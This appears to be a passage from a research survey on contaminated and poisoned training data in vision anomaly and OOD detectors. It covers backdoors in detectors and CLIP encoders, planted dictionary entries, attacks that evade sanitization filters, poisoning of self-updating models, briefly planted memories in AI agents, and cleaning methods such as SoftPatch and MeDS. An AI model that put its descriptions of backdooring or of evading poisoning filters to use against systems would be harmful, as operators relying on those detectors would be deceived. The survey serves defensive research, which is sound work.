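The weights change gradually because early scores are unreliable. For detectors that normally learn from artificial outliers, the weights can fall to −1, which trains the network to treat the suspected images as unfamiliar. This lets the detector learn from real OOD images, but a rare valid image with a high score could teach it to reject similar images.

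Li and colleagues applied the framework to ten detectors. Some use a network that compresses and rebuilds an image to estimate how likely the image is, and others use a classifier's outputs. None of them keeps a dictionary of individual reference vectors, so the results show what reweighting does for training but not how much it would improve a kNN detector. The table gives AUROC for VOS, one of the detectors designed for artificial outliers.

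| ID and OOD collections | Contamination rate (training images) | Clean training | Contaminated training | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, letters | 1% | 100% | 84.8% | 96.0% |
| Handwritten digits, letters | 10% | 100% | 60.5% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10, faces | 2% | 64% | 56.5% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet, iNaturalist | 1% | 63.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |

On digits, reweighting recovered about three-quarters of the performance lost at 1% contamination and half at 10%. On ImageNet it recovered most of a small loss, but even clean training gave an AUROC of only 63.8%, so the detector was still poor after reweighting. The contaminating images came from the same collection as the OOD test images, so these tests measure how well a detector flags a kind of object it has wrongly learned to accept. Contamination might harm the detection of other kinds less.

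The framework also estimates the contamination rate, which is useful because builders rarely know it. When the true rate was 5%, *Beyond Clean Training Data* reports errors of at most 0.8 percentage points.

### Training that hides a response to a mark

An attacker can also poison training data to create a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular mark. The network behaves normally on ordinary images, so the usual tests don't reveal the backdoor. Taghavi and Mirzaei (2024) showed in *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* that such a backdoor can make marked OOD images pass as ID. They assumed the attacker had access to 10% of the training images, and tested street scenes, faces, brain scans and CIFAR images.

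They tried four detectors on the street scenes. They also applied seven published defences, each of which retrains the network, removes suspicious units or filters its features. The table gives AUROC, and its last column shows the range across the seven defences.

| Detector | Unmarked images | Marked images | Marked images, after a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax share | 84.1% | 2.3% | 9.2% to 15.8% |
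| ODIN, an adjusted softmax score | 79.7% | 7.3% | 14.2% to 19.7% |
| kNN | 83.9% | 2.5% | 9.3% to 16.0% |
| Gaussian mixture | 80.2% | 5.1% | 12.4% to 18.2% |

The figures fall far below 50% partly because the test also marked ID images to make them look unfamiliar. With marks only on OOD images, Taghavi and Mirzaei report 19.8% for the softmax score in one comparison and 2.5% in another. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but in both comparisons the detector usually ranked the marked OOD images as more familiar than the ID ones.

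Measuring distances in feature space helped against wrong labels but gave no protection against this attack. The attacker doesn't need to plant an entry in the dictionary, because the encoder can place a marked image close to genuine ones. *BadSAD* (2024) describes a similar attack on an anomaly detector that learns from both labelled and unlabelled images.

### Does a frozen public encoder avoid the problem?

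Many builders download an encoder and use it frozen, without further training, as PatchCore and AnomalyDINO do. This protects the features from accidental errors in the builder's own labels and images, although those errors can still contaminate the dictionary.

The advantage disappears if the builder fine-tunes the encoder on those data. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues took ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on half the classes of a bird or aircraft dataset, with random errors in the labels. They then tested how well 20 detectors could detect images from the other half. As the label error rate rose, AUROC moved towards 50% across the detectors.

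Even without fine-tuning, the builder depends on how someone else trained the encoder. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models trained with different methods. A model's classification accuracy did not reliably predict how well OOD detection worked on it, and many detectors did worse on models that departed from the standard training recipe. Li and colleagues point out that CLIP has 0% accuracy on some classes, which makes it risky for a specialised field such as medicine unless someone has tested it there.

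Public training data contain bad examples too. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) examined CC3M, a collection of captioned images from the web. In some entries, a notice that the image was no longer available had replaced the image, but the original caption remained. The study also found a picture of a birthday cake that seems to have become an accidental backdoor. The researchers recovered a corresponding pattern from their own CLIP model and from a public OpenCLIP model, so an encoder can have such a flaw even if nobody attacked it.

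Users usually can't inspect the training data behind a public encoder, but they can test how it treats each input. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose one such test in *BackdoorIDS*. The test masks more and more of an image and encodes each version. If the resulting vectors form more than one cluster, it flags the image, because a hidden mark may have controlled the vector until the mask covered it.

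*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) checks an encoder by comparing it with others. Large encoders tend to rate the same images as similar, even when they were trained differently. The method trains a small network on clean images to recognize which vectors from different encoders belong together. A poor match then suggests that the encoder under inspection has responded to a mark. This requires no access to that encoder's training data, but it assumes that the other encoders are clean. If they were trained on the same web images, they could share a flaw and give the same wrong answer. The birthday cake pattern, found in two separate CLIP models, suggests that this can happen.

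## What can an attacker achieve by planting references?

An attacker can contaminate the reference set by supplying examples that the detector's builder will store, without corrupting the encoder as Taghavi and Mirzaei did. For example, a parts supplier might slip pictures of scratched parts into a factory's reference images so that the inspection system later passes parts with the same scratch. Planted references can do more damage than accidental contamination because the attacker can choose the most harmful entries.

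### Access, knowledge and goals

A threat model describes what an attacker can change, what they know and what they want. The most limited access that is still useful to an attacker is the ability to add data. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, give the example of a web server, where anyone can send a request but outsiders can't edit the stored ones. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) also considers attackers who alter existing records of normal operation, perhaps by breaking into the database of past sensor readings. Altering records doesn't change how many there are, so counting them wouldn't reveal the attack.

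The attacker in the industrial study knows the features and the general method, but can't touch the validation or test data. Kloft and Laskov assume the attacker also knows the trained model. They argue that security shouldn't depend on keeping the method secret, and that someone who can observe the same traffic can build nearly the same model.

An attacker may want to get one particular input accepted or to make the detector miss more anomalies in general. Others want to cause so many false alarms that the operator switches the detector off.

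By planting an entry in the reference set, an attacker can get the same input past the detector repeatedly without altering it. If the attacker disguises inputs instead, they have to alter each new one until it resembles genuine entries.

### Finding a good entry to plant

An attacker can easily get a single input past a kNN detector by planting k entries close enough to it. Hiding many different inputs with only a few entries is harder. Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2022), in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*, studied this problem for kNN classifiers, which give an input the most common label among its k nearest neighbours.

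Each target input can be pictured at the centre of a ball whose radius is the distance to its nearest training example. When k = 1, an example planted inside the ball becomes the new nearest neighbour and decides the label. The best single example to plant therefore lies inside as many balls as possible. A kNN detector has a similar geometry, except that all the balls have the same radius, which is the alarm threshold.

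Vartanian and colleagues proved that finding this best example is NP-hard, even when k = 1 and the attacker plants only one example. An algorithm that solved every case quickly could also be used to solve many famous problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

This hardness does not prevent attacks, because it applies to finding the exact optimum in the worst case, and an attacker needs only a good answer for one dataset. A greedy attack, which adds one good example at a time, is often enough. With k = 1, it reaches at least 63% of the best possible number of targets if it finds the best example at each step. The guarantee is weaker for larger k. In tests on 10,000 handwritten digits with k = 1, planting ten examples (0.1% of the training set) changed the labels of more than half of the 50 targets on average.

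High-dimensional data made the attack easier. On random data, the best single example captured about 2.7 of ten targets in two dimensions and all ten in 32 dimensions. Reducing the digits from 784 numbers to 32 cut the attacker's success by 12% to 26%, depending on how many examples the attacker could plant, and barely raised the classifier's error rate, from 10.2% to 10.3%. On recordings of human movement, the same defence cut the attacker's success by only 8% to 11% and raised the error rate from 8.7% to 11.1%.

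### Counting the entries that a vote can tolerate

A certificate is a proof that no attack up to a given size can change a particular decision. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* that kNN classifiers inherently provide such certificates, because each planted example can change at most one vote.

Suppose k = 11, and a picture has eight neighbours labelled "frog" and three labelled "truck". At worst, a planted truck pushes a frog out of the eleven nearest, which changes the vote to 7–4. A second makes it 6–5, and "frog" still wins. A third makes it 5–6. The label is therefore safe against any two planted examples. In general, if the leading label has a votes and the runner-up b, the label is safe against

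⌈(a − b)/2⌉ − 1

planted examples, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Some ties allow one more.

Ensembles offer a similar guarantee. The builder splits the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and lets the classifiers vote. An added example goes into only one part, so it can corrupt only one classifier. Changing an existing example can corrupt two, because the example may move from one part to another. If the classifiers learn from overlapping random subsamples, a single example may affect many of them.

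Nearest-neighbour voting needs fewer assumptions about how damage spreads, and its guarantees were stronger in practice. Jia and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a method provably still classifies correctly. With 1,000 poisoned examples in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the certified accuracy of a version that counts votes from every neighbour within a fixed radius was 22.9% higher than that of the method using overlapping subsamples and 40.8% higher than that of the method using separate parts. Part of this advantage came from considering several test inputs together, because an attacker with three examples, for instance, may be able to change the label of either of two inputs but not both.

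Jia and colleagues used k = 5,000 for the kNN version of these guarantees, and a larger k lowers accuracy when there is no attack. When they used CLIP's features, they also had to assume that the encoder was clean.

The proof also treats k as fixed. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, point out that builders often tune k on the same data that an attacker may have poisoned. A planted example far from the test input can then change that input's predicted label by changing the chosen k, such as from 3 to 5. Their method covers this case. With up to 150 poisoned examples in CIFAR-10, it either found a successful attack or proved there was none for every test input. The method of Jia and colleagues, which can only prove safety, did so for 10% of them.

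### When the output is a distance

A kNN detector can withstand up to k − 1 planted entries near an OOD input that has no genuine entries within the threshold, as the earlier example with k = 5 showed. With k = 11, it can withstand ten, whereas a detector that took a vote among eleven neighbours could withstand at most five.

A builder who suspects that the dictionary already contains planted entries can check how many entries an accepted input could lose and still be accepted. Suppose k = 50 and an input has 80 entries within the threshold. Even if 30 of them were planted, the other 50 would be enough to accept it. An input with exactly 50 would be rejected if it lost even one.

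Another option is to combine several scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, certify numeric predictions by taking a median and counting how many values an attacker would have to change to push it past a limit. A detector could apply this by splitting its dictionary into eleven parts and taking the median of the eleven nearest-neighbour distances.

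Suppose all eleven distances are 0.9 and the threshold is 0.6. A planted entry can reduce one distance to zero, but the median stays at 0.9 until six parts contain planted entries. The mean would fall below the threshold with only four. However, each part has only an eleventh of the genuine references, so rare but valid inputs look more out-of-distribution, much as they do with a large k.

### Getting past a filter

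Builders can also try to remove planted entries before using the data. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) found that the strongest known attacks on linear classifiers produced examples quite unlike genuine ones, so an outlier filter could catch them. However, those attacks were not designed to avoid detection.

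Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks that evade filters meant to remove poisoned training data. They tested five filters, including one that removed examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour and one that removed examples far from their class mean. Despite the filters, adding poisoned data equal to 3% of the clean data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

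The nearest-neighbour filter fails because planted examples that sit close together make each other look normal, as in any tight cluster of bad entries. The class-mean filter is harder to defeat with a small group, but examples can stay within its limit and still do harm together. Koh and colleagues' attacker had the clean training data and the test set, among other information, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical one. They also fitted the filters to the poisoned data. A filter that measures distances only to verified examples, like the one Kalantary and Khoramdel used for steel, wouldn't count planted examples as neighbours.

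Hammoudeh and Lowd see this as a general weakness of defences without proofs, since attackers can adapt to them, often with little effort. Similar problems have since appeared in the memories of AI agents, which store text and retrieve the entries most similar to a new query. In *MEMSAD* (2026), a detector of planted memories had an AUROC of 91.4% against one attack but caught only 40% of the planted entries at its operating threshold. (The share was higher in other tests, with different calibration and numbers of planted entries.)

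A larger memory helped against some attacks. With 1,000 entries, two attacks that used ordinary queries became 4.6 and 7.1 times less effective, because genuine entries often matched the queries better than the planted ones did. An attack that also put a trigger in the query still succeeded every time. Enlarging an ID dictionary would probably help a detector less, because few genuine entries resemble the OOD input that the attacker wants to hide.

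### Dragging a detector that keeps learning

If a detector updates itself while in use, an attacker can plant references by submitting inputs. Kloft and Laskov calculated how far an attacker can shift a detector that stores the mean of past inputs, accepts any input within a radius r of the mean, and updates the mean with each input it accepts. To get a more distant input accepted, the attacker first has to move the mean towards it.

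Suppose the attacker supplies all the new inputs. Each accepted input is at most r from the mean, so if the detector gives it a weight of 1/n, the mean moves by at most r/n. Moving it by one radius takes n inputs, and moving it by two takes 2n. If the detector starts with n inputs and never forgets any, each new one counts for less, and i planted inputs move the mean by at most

ln(1 + i/n)

radii. One radius then takes about 1.7n inputs and two take 6.4n. But a detector that never forgets also adapts very slowly to genuine changes.

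Genuine inputs limit the attacker further by pulling the mean back. Let ν be the attacker's share of the inputs and D the distance the mean has moved, measured in radii. A planted input moves the mean outwards by up to 1/n, while a genuine one moves it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected shift never exceeds

D = ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker who supplies 5% of the inputs can therefore move the mean by only about 0.053 radii on average, no matter how long the attack lasts.

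This calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting all genuine inputs. Once the mean has moved, it may reject some of them, and those no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α, the system returns to a safe earlier state and stops updating. The bound on the expected shift becomes

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)),

or about 0.058 radii for ν = 5% and α = 0.5%.

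They tested the theory on real web requests and 20 kinds of attack on web servers. For one of these attacks to succeed, the mean had to move by 0.18 radii, which by the formula requires the attacker to control 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. The required share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2% across the 20 attacks, so the protection is weak against attacks that already look almost normal.

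The bound doesn't apply to kNN dictionaries. Genuine inputs move a shifted mean back, but they don't weaken a planted entry, which keeps its full effect until the detector removes it.

Face recognition is a closer comparison, because some systems add newly accepted pictures to a user's stored feature vectors. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) tested attackers who had one photograph of the user and access to the camera, but not to the stored vectors. The attackers tried to gradually change what the system accepted as the user's face until it accepted their own. Those who knew the encoder succeeded in over 70% of cases, with fewer than ten attempts to add a picture. Without knowledge of the encoder, the success rate was about 15%. The system's ordinary error rates hardly changed, so the user would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

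Lovisotto and colleagues' countermeasure checks for updates that keep moving in the same direction. It detected over 99% of attacks after two planted pictures, but legitimate changes in appearance can also produce this pattern. When they set the threshold so that missed attacks and false alarms were equally common, both rates were 7% to 14%.

Some detectors that keep learning are hard to poison. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried to poison detectors that monitor industrial equipment. These detectors learn to reconstruct normal sensor readings and are periodically retrained. The poisoning could hide only a few types and sizes of attack.

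### Poisoning a model through its test inputs

Test-time adaptation updates a classifier's weights during use to help it handle changes such as blurred or noisy images. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) reported that ten poisoned inputs could reduce a model's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier studies gave attackers unrealistic advantages, such as submitting all their inputs before adaptation began or seeing other users' images. In the paper's tests, the attacker knows the original model but not its updated weights, sees only their own inputs and shares the input stream with honest users. The table gives the error rate on honest users' images from a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, with poisoned inputs spread evenly through the stream. Without adaptation,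 it was 43.8%.

| Adaptation method | No attack | Worst of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| RPL | 21.0% | 72.4% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| TTAC | 17.4% | 34.0% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% |

TENT and RPL learn from their own predictions without filtering the inputs, and they did far worse under attack than a model that never adapted. CoTTA and ROID average the weights over time, which limits the effect of any one update. They were less secure on a corrupted version of ImageNet, where an uneven stream of poisoned inputs raised CoTTA's error rate from 62.5% to 72.4% and ROID's from 50.4% to 59.8%.

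These attacks change a model's weights, whereas Yang and colleagues' detector changes only its OOD dictionary. Anyone who can submit inputs still has some influence over that dictionary, because the detector stores the inputs that look least familiar. Nobody seems to have published a test of a deliberate attack on such a dictionary, so the risk has to be estimated from how the score works.

An attacker could fill the OOD dictionary with meaningless images that look stranger than any real OOD input. These images would stay there because the detector replaces the least strange entries first. If they were about equally dissimilar to all later inputs, the OOD dictionary would no longer help, but the ID dictionary would still work, so the detector would rank inputs much as a plain kNN detector does.

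Causing false alarms is harder, because a planted entry has to look unfamiliar enough to be admitted and also resemble genuine inputs. If a frog's k-th nearest ID entry is at distance r and a planted entry is at distance δ from the frog, the planted entry's k-th nearest ID entry is at most r + δ away. If r is 0.45 and the dictionary admits only inputs whose k-th distance is at least 1.2, δ must be at least 0.75, which limits the cosine between the frog and the planted entry to 0.72. The frog's cosine with its k-th ID neighbour is 0.90, so enough planted entries could reduce its score to 0.90 − 0.72 = 0.18, which would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.20. A strict admission rule therefore limits this attack but doesn't rule it out.

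## Which methods of cleaning a dictionary work?

The filter that Kalantary and Khoramdel tested on steel needs two images that someone has checked. Most cleaning methods use no checked images and have to find the bad entries from the contaminated data alone. These methods come from factory inspection, so "normal" here means defect-free, and they differ in the evidence they use to flag an entry as suspicious.

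### Patches with sparse surroundings

SoftPatch, which Jiang and colleagues built on PatchCore, gives every candidate patch an outlier score before the coreset rule runs. It compares a patch only with patches at the same position in the other training images. For example, it compares the top left corner of one bottle photograph with the top left corners of the others.

Jiang and colleagues tried three outlier scores: the distance to the nearest neighbour, the Mahalanobis distance from a Gaussian fitted at that position, and the local outlier factor (LOF). LOF worked best overall. It measures whether a patch's surroundings are emptier than those of its neighbours:

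1. Let d(b) be the distance from a patch b to its own k-th neighbour. The reach distance from p to b is ‖p − b‖ or d(b), whichever is larger.
2. The density of p is 1 divided by the average reach distance from p to its k nearest neighbours.
3. The LOF of p is the average density of those neighbours divided by the density of p.

A LOF near 1 means that a patch is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a high LOF indicates an outlier. Suppose one group of normal patches has gaps of 1, another has gaps of 5, and a defect lies 4 away from the tight group. By nearest-neighbour distance, the patches in the loose group seem more anomalous than the defect, because their distance is 5 and the defect's is 4. With k = 1, the defect has a LOF of 4 and the patches in the loose group have a LOF of 1.

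SoftPatch uses k = 6 and discards the 15% of patches with the highest LOF. The coreset rule then selects from the rest, and the dictionary stores each entry's LOF as a weight w. If m is the entry closest to a test patch p, the patch's score is

w(m) · ‖p − m‖.

A patch that matches a doubtful entry therefore gets a higher score, which PatchCore's own correction can't achieve. The weights made little difference, though. On MVTec AD with 10% defective images, removal alone gave an image-level AUROC of 98.5%, and adding the weights gave 98.6%.

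The 15% cut is the same for every dataset, so the builder doesn't need to know the contamination rate. The cut is also much larger than the likely share of contaminated patches. If 10% of the images are defective and a typical defect affects 8% of the patches in its image, only 0.8% of all patches are contaminated, so well over 90% of the discarded patches must be normal.

SoftPatch scored 98.2% when the test included the injected images, compared with 68.3% for PatchCore. With those images excluded, SoftPatch was only 0.2 points better. On VisA, with 8% defective images and none of them in the test, Jiang and colleagues found that SoftPatch was slightly worse than PatchCore at classifying whole images (93.7% against 94.4%). SoftPatch was better at locating defects in both collections, with a pixel-level AUROC of 97.9% against 95.6% on MVTec AD and 98.5% against 96.4% on VisA.

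LOF becomes less reliable as contamination rises, because more defects have other defects as close neighbours. The Gaussian score is less accurate at low contamination but more stable as contamination rises. The later method, SoftPatch+, converts both scores to ranks and averages them. The table gives image-level AUROC on MVTec AD, with slightly altered copies of test defects in the training data.

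| Contamination rate (images) | PatchCore | SoftPatch with LOF | SoftPatch with Gaussian | SoftPatch+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77.3% | 98.1% | 92.6% | 97.7% |
| 20% | 54.6% | 97.1% | 92.3% | 97.8% |
| 30% | 36.6% | 94.5% | 91.8% | 97.3% |
| 40% | 23.9% | 90.2% | 91.1% | 95.0% |

Jiang and colleagues also compared removing patches with removing whole images. At 10% contamination, SoftPatch scored 98.0% when it removed patches and 93.5% when it removed images. At 40%, the scores were 89.6% and 44.8%. Removing patches keeps the intact parts of a defective product in the dictionary. But when Chae and colleagues tested a version of SoftPatch's rule and their own image filter, CleanCon, in the same detectors, CleanCon had the higher pixel-level average precision in five of six settings. In the sixth, SoftPatch's rule scored 41.5 and CleanCon scored 40.1, even though SoftPatch's rule left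 a more contaminated dictionary.

### Patches that recur across images

According to Safarov and colleagues, InReaCh (McIntosh and Albu, 2023) keeps a patch only if it belongs to a chain of mutual nearest neighbours that runs through most of the training images. Two patches from different images are mutual nearest neighbours if each is the patch in its own image that best matches the other.

A scratch usually fails this test. Its closest match in a second image might be a dark edge, but that edge's closest match in the first image is probably the corresponding edge, not the scratch. *Isolating to Harness* (2025) refers to the resulting chains as channels of high-confidence patches.

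InReaCh loses accuracy even when there is nothing to remove. On clean MVTec AD data, Safarov and colleagues measured an image-level AUROC of 92.0% for InReaCh, against 98.8% for SoftPatch. For capsules, InReaCh scored only 52.5%. This would be expected if its strict requirement discards normal patches that vary between images, although the test doesn't show that this is the cause. *Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection* (2025) also points out that defective patches in InReaCh's channels can have statistics similar to those of normal patches, and then pass as normal.

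### Labels that a network makes up

FUN-AD, by Im, Son and Hong (2025), uses suspected defects as training examples instead of throwing them away. It measures the nearest-neighbour distances of the training patches, labels the distant ones defective and the others normal, and trains a network to tell the two apart. It rebuilds its dictionary repeatedly during training. *Leveraging Learning Bias* notes that the network can learn the wrong patterns if labels are wrong at any stage.

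Clean data cause a different problem, which is that FUN-AD labels some normal patches "defective". It rescales the distances so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1 before applying a threshold. Suppose the distances in a clean dataset range from 2 to 3 and the threshold is 0.5. Every patch with a distance above 2.5 gets the label, although none is defective. If we add one real defect at a distance of 12, the normal patches fall between 0 and 0.1 after rescaling, and only the defect gets the label.

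The measurements fit this account. Safarov and colleagues found that FUN-AD's AUROC on MVTec AD rose from 81.9% with clean data to 95.5% when they added ten defective images for every 100 clean ones. With clean toothbrush images, it was 51.4%, close to chance. But the test sets for the contaminated runs also included the added defective images, so FUN-AD had already trained on some of the images it was tested on. Labelling those images correctly would have raised its AUROC, so avoiding the problem with clean data doesn't fully explain the rise.

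### Small random dictionaries

MeDS, the method of Safarov and colleagues, builds 100 dictionaries, each from a random 10% of the data, and averages a patch's nearest-neighbour distance over all of them. It is based on the observation that a small random dictionary usually contains something similar to a common patch but often nothing similar to a rare one.

To see why a dictionary's size matters, suppose a normal patch has close matches in 200 other training images and a defect has close matches in three. Among dictionaries that leave out the patch's own image, the distance is 1 if the dictionary includes any of the matching images and 10 if it doesn't. A dictionary that keeps a share q of the images misses all n matches with a probability of about (1 − q)ⁿ.

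| Share of images kept | Average distance, normal patch | Average distance, defect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 2.2 | 9.7 | 7.5 |
| 0.1% | 8.4 | 10.0 | 1.6 |

The defect is hard to detect with a full dictionary, which always contains its three matches. A tiny dictionary has no matches for the defect or for normal patches. The gap between their scores is largest at an intermediate dictionary size, and Safarov and colleagues proved a similar result for an approximation of this gap. Averaging the score over 100 dictionaries makes it less dependent on any one draw.

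The MeDS paper describes the dictionaries as samples of individual patches in its main text, but as samples of whole images in its appendix. Sampling whole images should work much better if the patches of a defect resemble one another. A random 10% of all patches would almost certainly include one of the defect's patches, while a random 10% of the images would leave out the defective image 90% of the time.

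The random dictionaries are the first of three stages in MeDS. In the second, MeDS trains a student network to reconstruct the encoder's feature vectors, aiming to make its error on each patch match the averaged distance. Networks tend to learn common patterns before rare ones, so the student's errors shrink first on normal patches, which widens the gap between normal and anomalous patches.

In the last stage, the student selects the images it continues training on. Each image's score is the average of its highest 1% of patch errors. At first, the student uses only images that score below the median for their product. It then gradually raises this limit by up to one median absolute deviation (the typical distance of a score from the median). This resembles the reweighted training of Li and colleagues, except that each image is either included or excluded instead of weighted. The finished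 detector uses the student's reconstruction error and keeps none of the dictionaries.

Safarov and colleagues applied MeDS to Dinomaly, a detector that also works by reconstruction. With 40% noise on MVTec AD, the combination reached an image-level AUROC of 99.16%, against 87.4% for Dinomaly alone. (Another table in the same paper lists 90.5% for Dinomaly alone.) The averaged dictionaries alone reached 92.2%, so they account for only part of the improvement. The trained student reached 98.8%. Self-selection then helped most with locating defects, raising pixel-level average precision from 56.9% to 68.1%.

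The 99.16% needs qualifying because the injected defects were also in the test set. The "40%" means up to 40 defective images per 100 clean ones, or at most 28.6% of the mixture. MVTec AD has 3,629 clean training images and only 1,258 defective test images, too few to reach that ratio for every product. For nine of the 15 products, including bottles and hazelnuts, every defective test image must have been in the training data. Across all 15 products, about 93% of the defective test images were in the training data.

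Unlike PatchCore, MeDS could benefit from this overlap, because its second stage trains the student to give high errors to any of these photographs that the random dictionaries have already flagged. The result therefore shows that MeDS can sort a contaminated training set well, but it is weaker evidence that MeDS can detect defects the student has never seen.

### Results side by side

The table gives image-level AUROC on MVTec AD. Three of its columns come from Safarov and colleagues, who trained one detector for all 15 products and left the injected images in the test. The 5% contamination column gives results from FUN-AD's developers, collected by Chae and colleagues, with the injected images excluded from the test.

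| Method | What it assumes | Clean data | About 5% of images, excluded from test | 10 per 100 clean images, included | Up to 40 per 100, included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftPatch | defects are among the 15% most isolated patches | 98.8% | 98.4% | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| InReaCh | normal patches recur in most images | 92.0% | 92.3% | 87.4% | 73.6% |
| FUN-AD | some images are defective | 81.9% | 98.5% | 95.5% | 97.7% |
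| MeDS with Dinomaly | most images are normal | 99.4% | not tested | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Dinomaly without cleaning | no image is defective | 99.6% | not tested | 95.2% | 87.4% |

None of these methods needs the exact contamination rate, but each can fail if its assumption is wrong. MeDS also requires knowing which product each image shows.

The methods use different encoders, which can matter as much as the cleaning, so a ranking of complete detectors does not show which cleaning rules work best. On VisA with 5% contamination, CleanCon had an image-level AUROC of 92.6% in a PatchCore detector and 97.7% in one that used DINOv2. SoftPatch had 89.8% and FUN-AD had 93.7%.

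MeDS has the best results in the table after contamination, and it loses only 0.3 points on clean data, which Safarov and colleagues attribute to the loss of some useful normal images. But its advantage is much smaller on Real-IAD, a larger collection with its own contamination protocol. At the highest noise setting, MeDS reached 91.0%, SoftPatch 88.4% and PatchCore, which does no cleaning, 88.1%. *Real-IAD* (2024) attributes PatchCore's resilience to differences between the stored defects and those in the test set.

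### When a defect is common or a valid product is rare

All four methods treat rarity as a sign of a defect. This fails when a worn tool leaves the same mark on many parts, or when a factory makes only a few units of a valid variant.

LOF shows how quickly the signal disappears. Suppose normal patches at some position have gaps of 1, and c images share an unusual mark at that position, 10 away from the normal patches. With k = 6 and c no larger than 6, each marked patch has c − 1 marked neighbours and 7 − c normal ones, and its LOF is approximately

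( (c − 1) + 10(7 − c) ) / 6.

Once seven images share the mark, all six neighbours of a marked patch are marked too, and the patch's LOF drops to about 1. The averaged distances in MeDS fall more slowly. The next table uses the same distances as before, 1 with a match and 10 without.

| Images that share the mark | LOF (k = 6) | Average distance over dictionaries with 10% of the images |
|---|---|---|
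| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| 7 | about 1 | 5.8 |
| 30 | about 1 | 1.4 |

An ordinary normal patch would score about 1 in both columns. Seven similar defects are therefore enough for LOF to miss them, while the small dictionaries still give them a high score. With 30, both methods give them nearly normal scores. If SoftPatch used the nearest-neighbour distance instead of LOF, it would miss as few as two similar defects.

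The table would be the same if the mark were a legitimate logo on a rare variant, so a rule that is better at catching small groups of defects is also more likely to discard small groups of valid products. InReaCh is at one extreme, since it should reject a mark that appears on a third of the products whether or not the mark is a defect. This is the tail-versus-noise trade-off again, and an attacker can also exploit it by planting a tight cluster of examples.

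The theorem behind MeDS excludes the problem by assuming that, within any distance, a normal patch has at least as many training patches around it as a defective one. A recurring defect or a rare normal variant can break this condition.

SoftPatch compares only patches at the same position, which gives it some protection that the table doesn't show. If scratches appear in different places on different images, each one may stay isolated in its comparison. This might help explain SoftPatch's success on the BTAD product whose training images already contained small scratches. Comparing by position would not help if a tool always marked the same spot.

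Jiang and colleagues address part of the objection. They chose LOF over the Gaussian score partly because a Gaussian can mistake a small valid cluster for noise, and their tests with altered copies imitate recurring defects. They also argue that if more than 40% of a factory's products are defective, it should fix production before worrying about the detector. But LOF can miss a recurring defect that is far rarer than that, such as one that appears in seven of 300 images (2.3%). They leave a dataset with realistic batches of defects to future work, so the case that matters most to a factory remains untested. Chae and colleagues also leave open how to keep rare valid patches without letting defects back in.

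Comparing dictionary entries with verified images avoids accepting a defect just because it is common, since occurring often doesn't make a defect more similar to a verified image. This method can still remove valid variants that are missing from the verified set, so a person has to check those.

### Asking a person

A person can tell a rare logo from a scratch, but checking every image takes a lot of work. MeDS can reduce the work by ranking the training images from most to least suspicious. With ten defective images per 100 clean ones, a reviewer who followed this ranking would find every defective image after checking 12.8% of the training set on average. A reviewer who used Dinomaly's own scores would have to check 27.9%. At the highest contamination rate, the averages were 33.4% with MeDS and 51.4% with Dinomaly's scores. Some cases are much worse than average, such as screws, where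 the reviewer would have to check 77% of the images at that rate even with MeDS.

*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) lets a reviewer correct a PatchCore dictionary once the detector is in use. The reviewer looks at an image the detector has misjudged and labels it "normal" or "defect".

- After a false alarm, the system adds patches from the image to the dictionary. A novelty rule admits only those farther from the existing entries than a typical normal patch is.
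- After a missed defect, the system finds the most isolated patch in the image and deletes the five dictionary entries closest to it.

Abbas and colleagues used the correct labels from MVTec AD to simulate the reviewer. They made corrections on 70% of each product's test images and measured the effect on the other 30%, repeating this with 20 random splits. When the initial dictionary was built on the full training set, corrections clearly helped for four of the 15 products.

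| Product | AUROC before | AUROC after, with every patch added | AUROC after, with the novelty rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | 82.6% | 97.2% | 92.7% |
| Metal nut | 90.0% | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Zipper | 87.7% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Screw | 87.0% | 91.1% | 91.8% |

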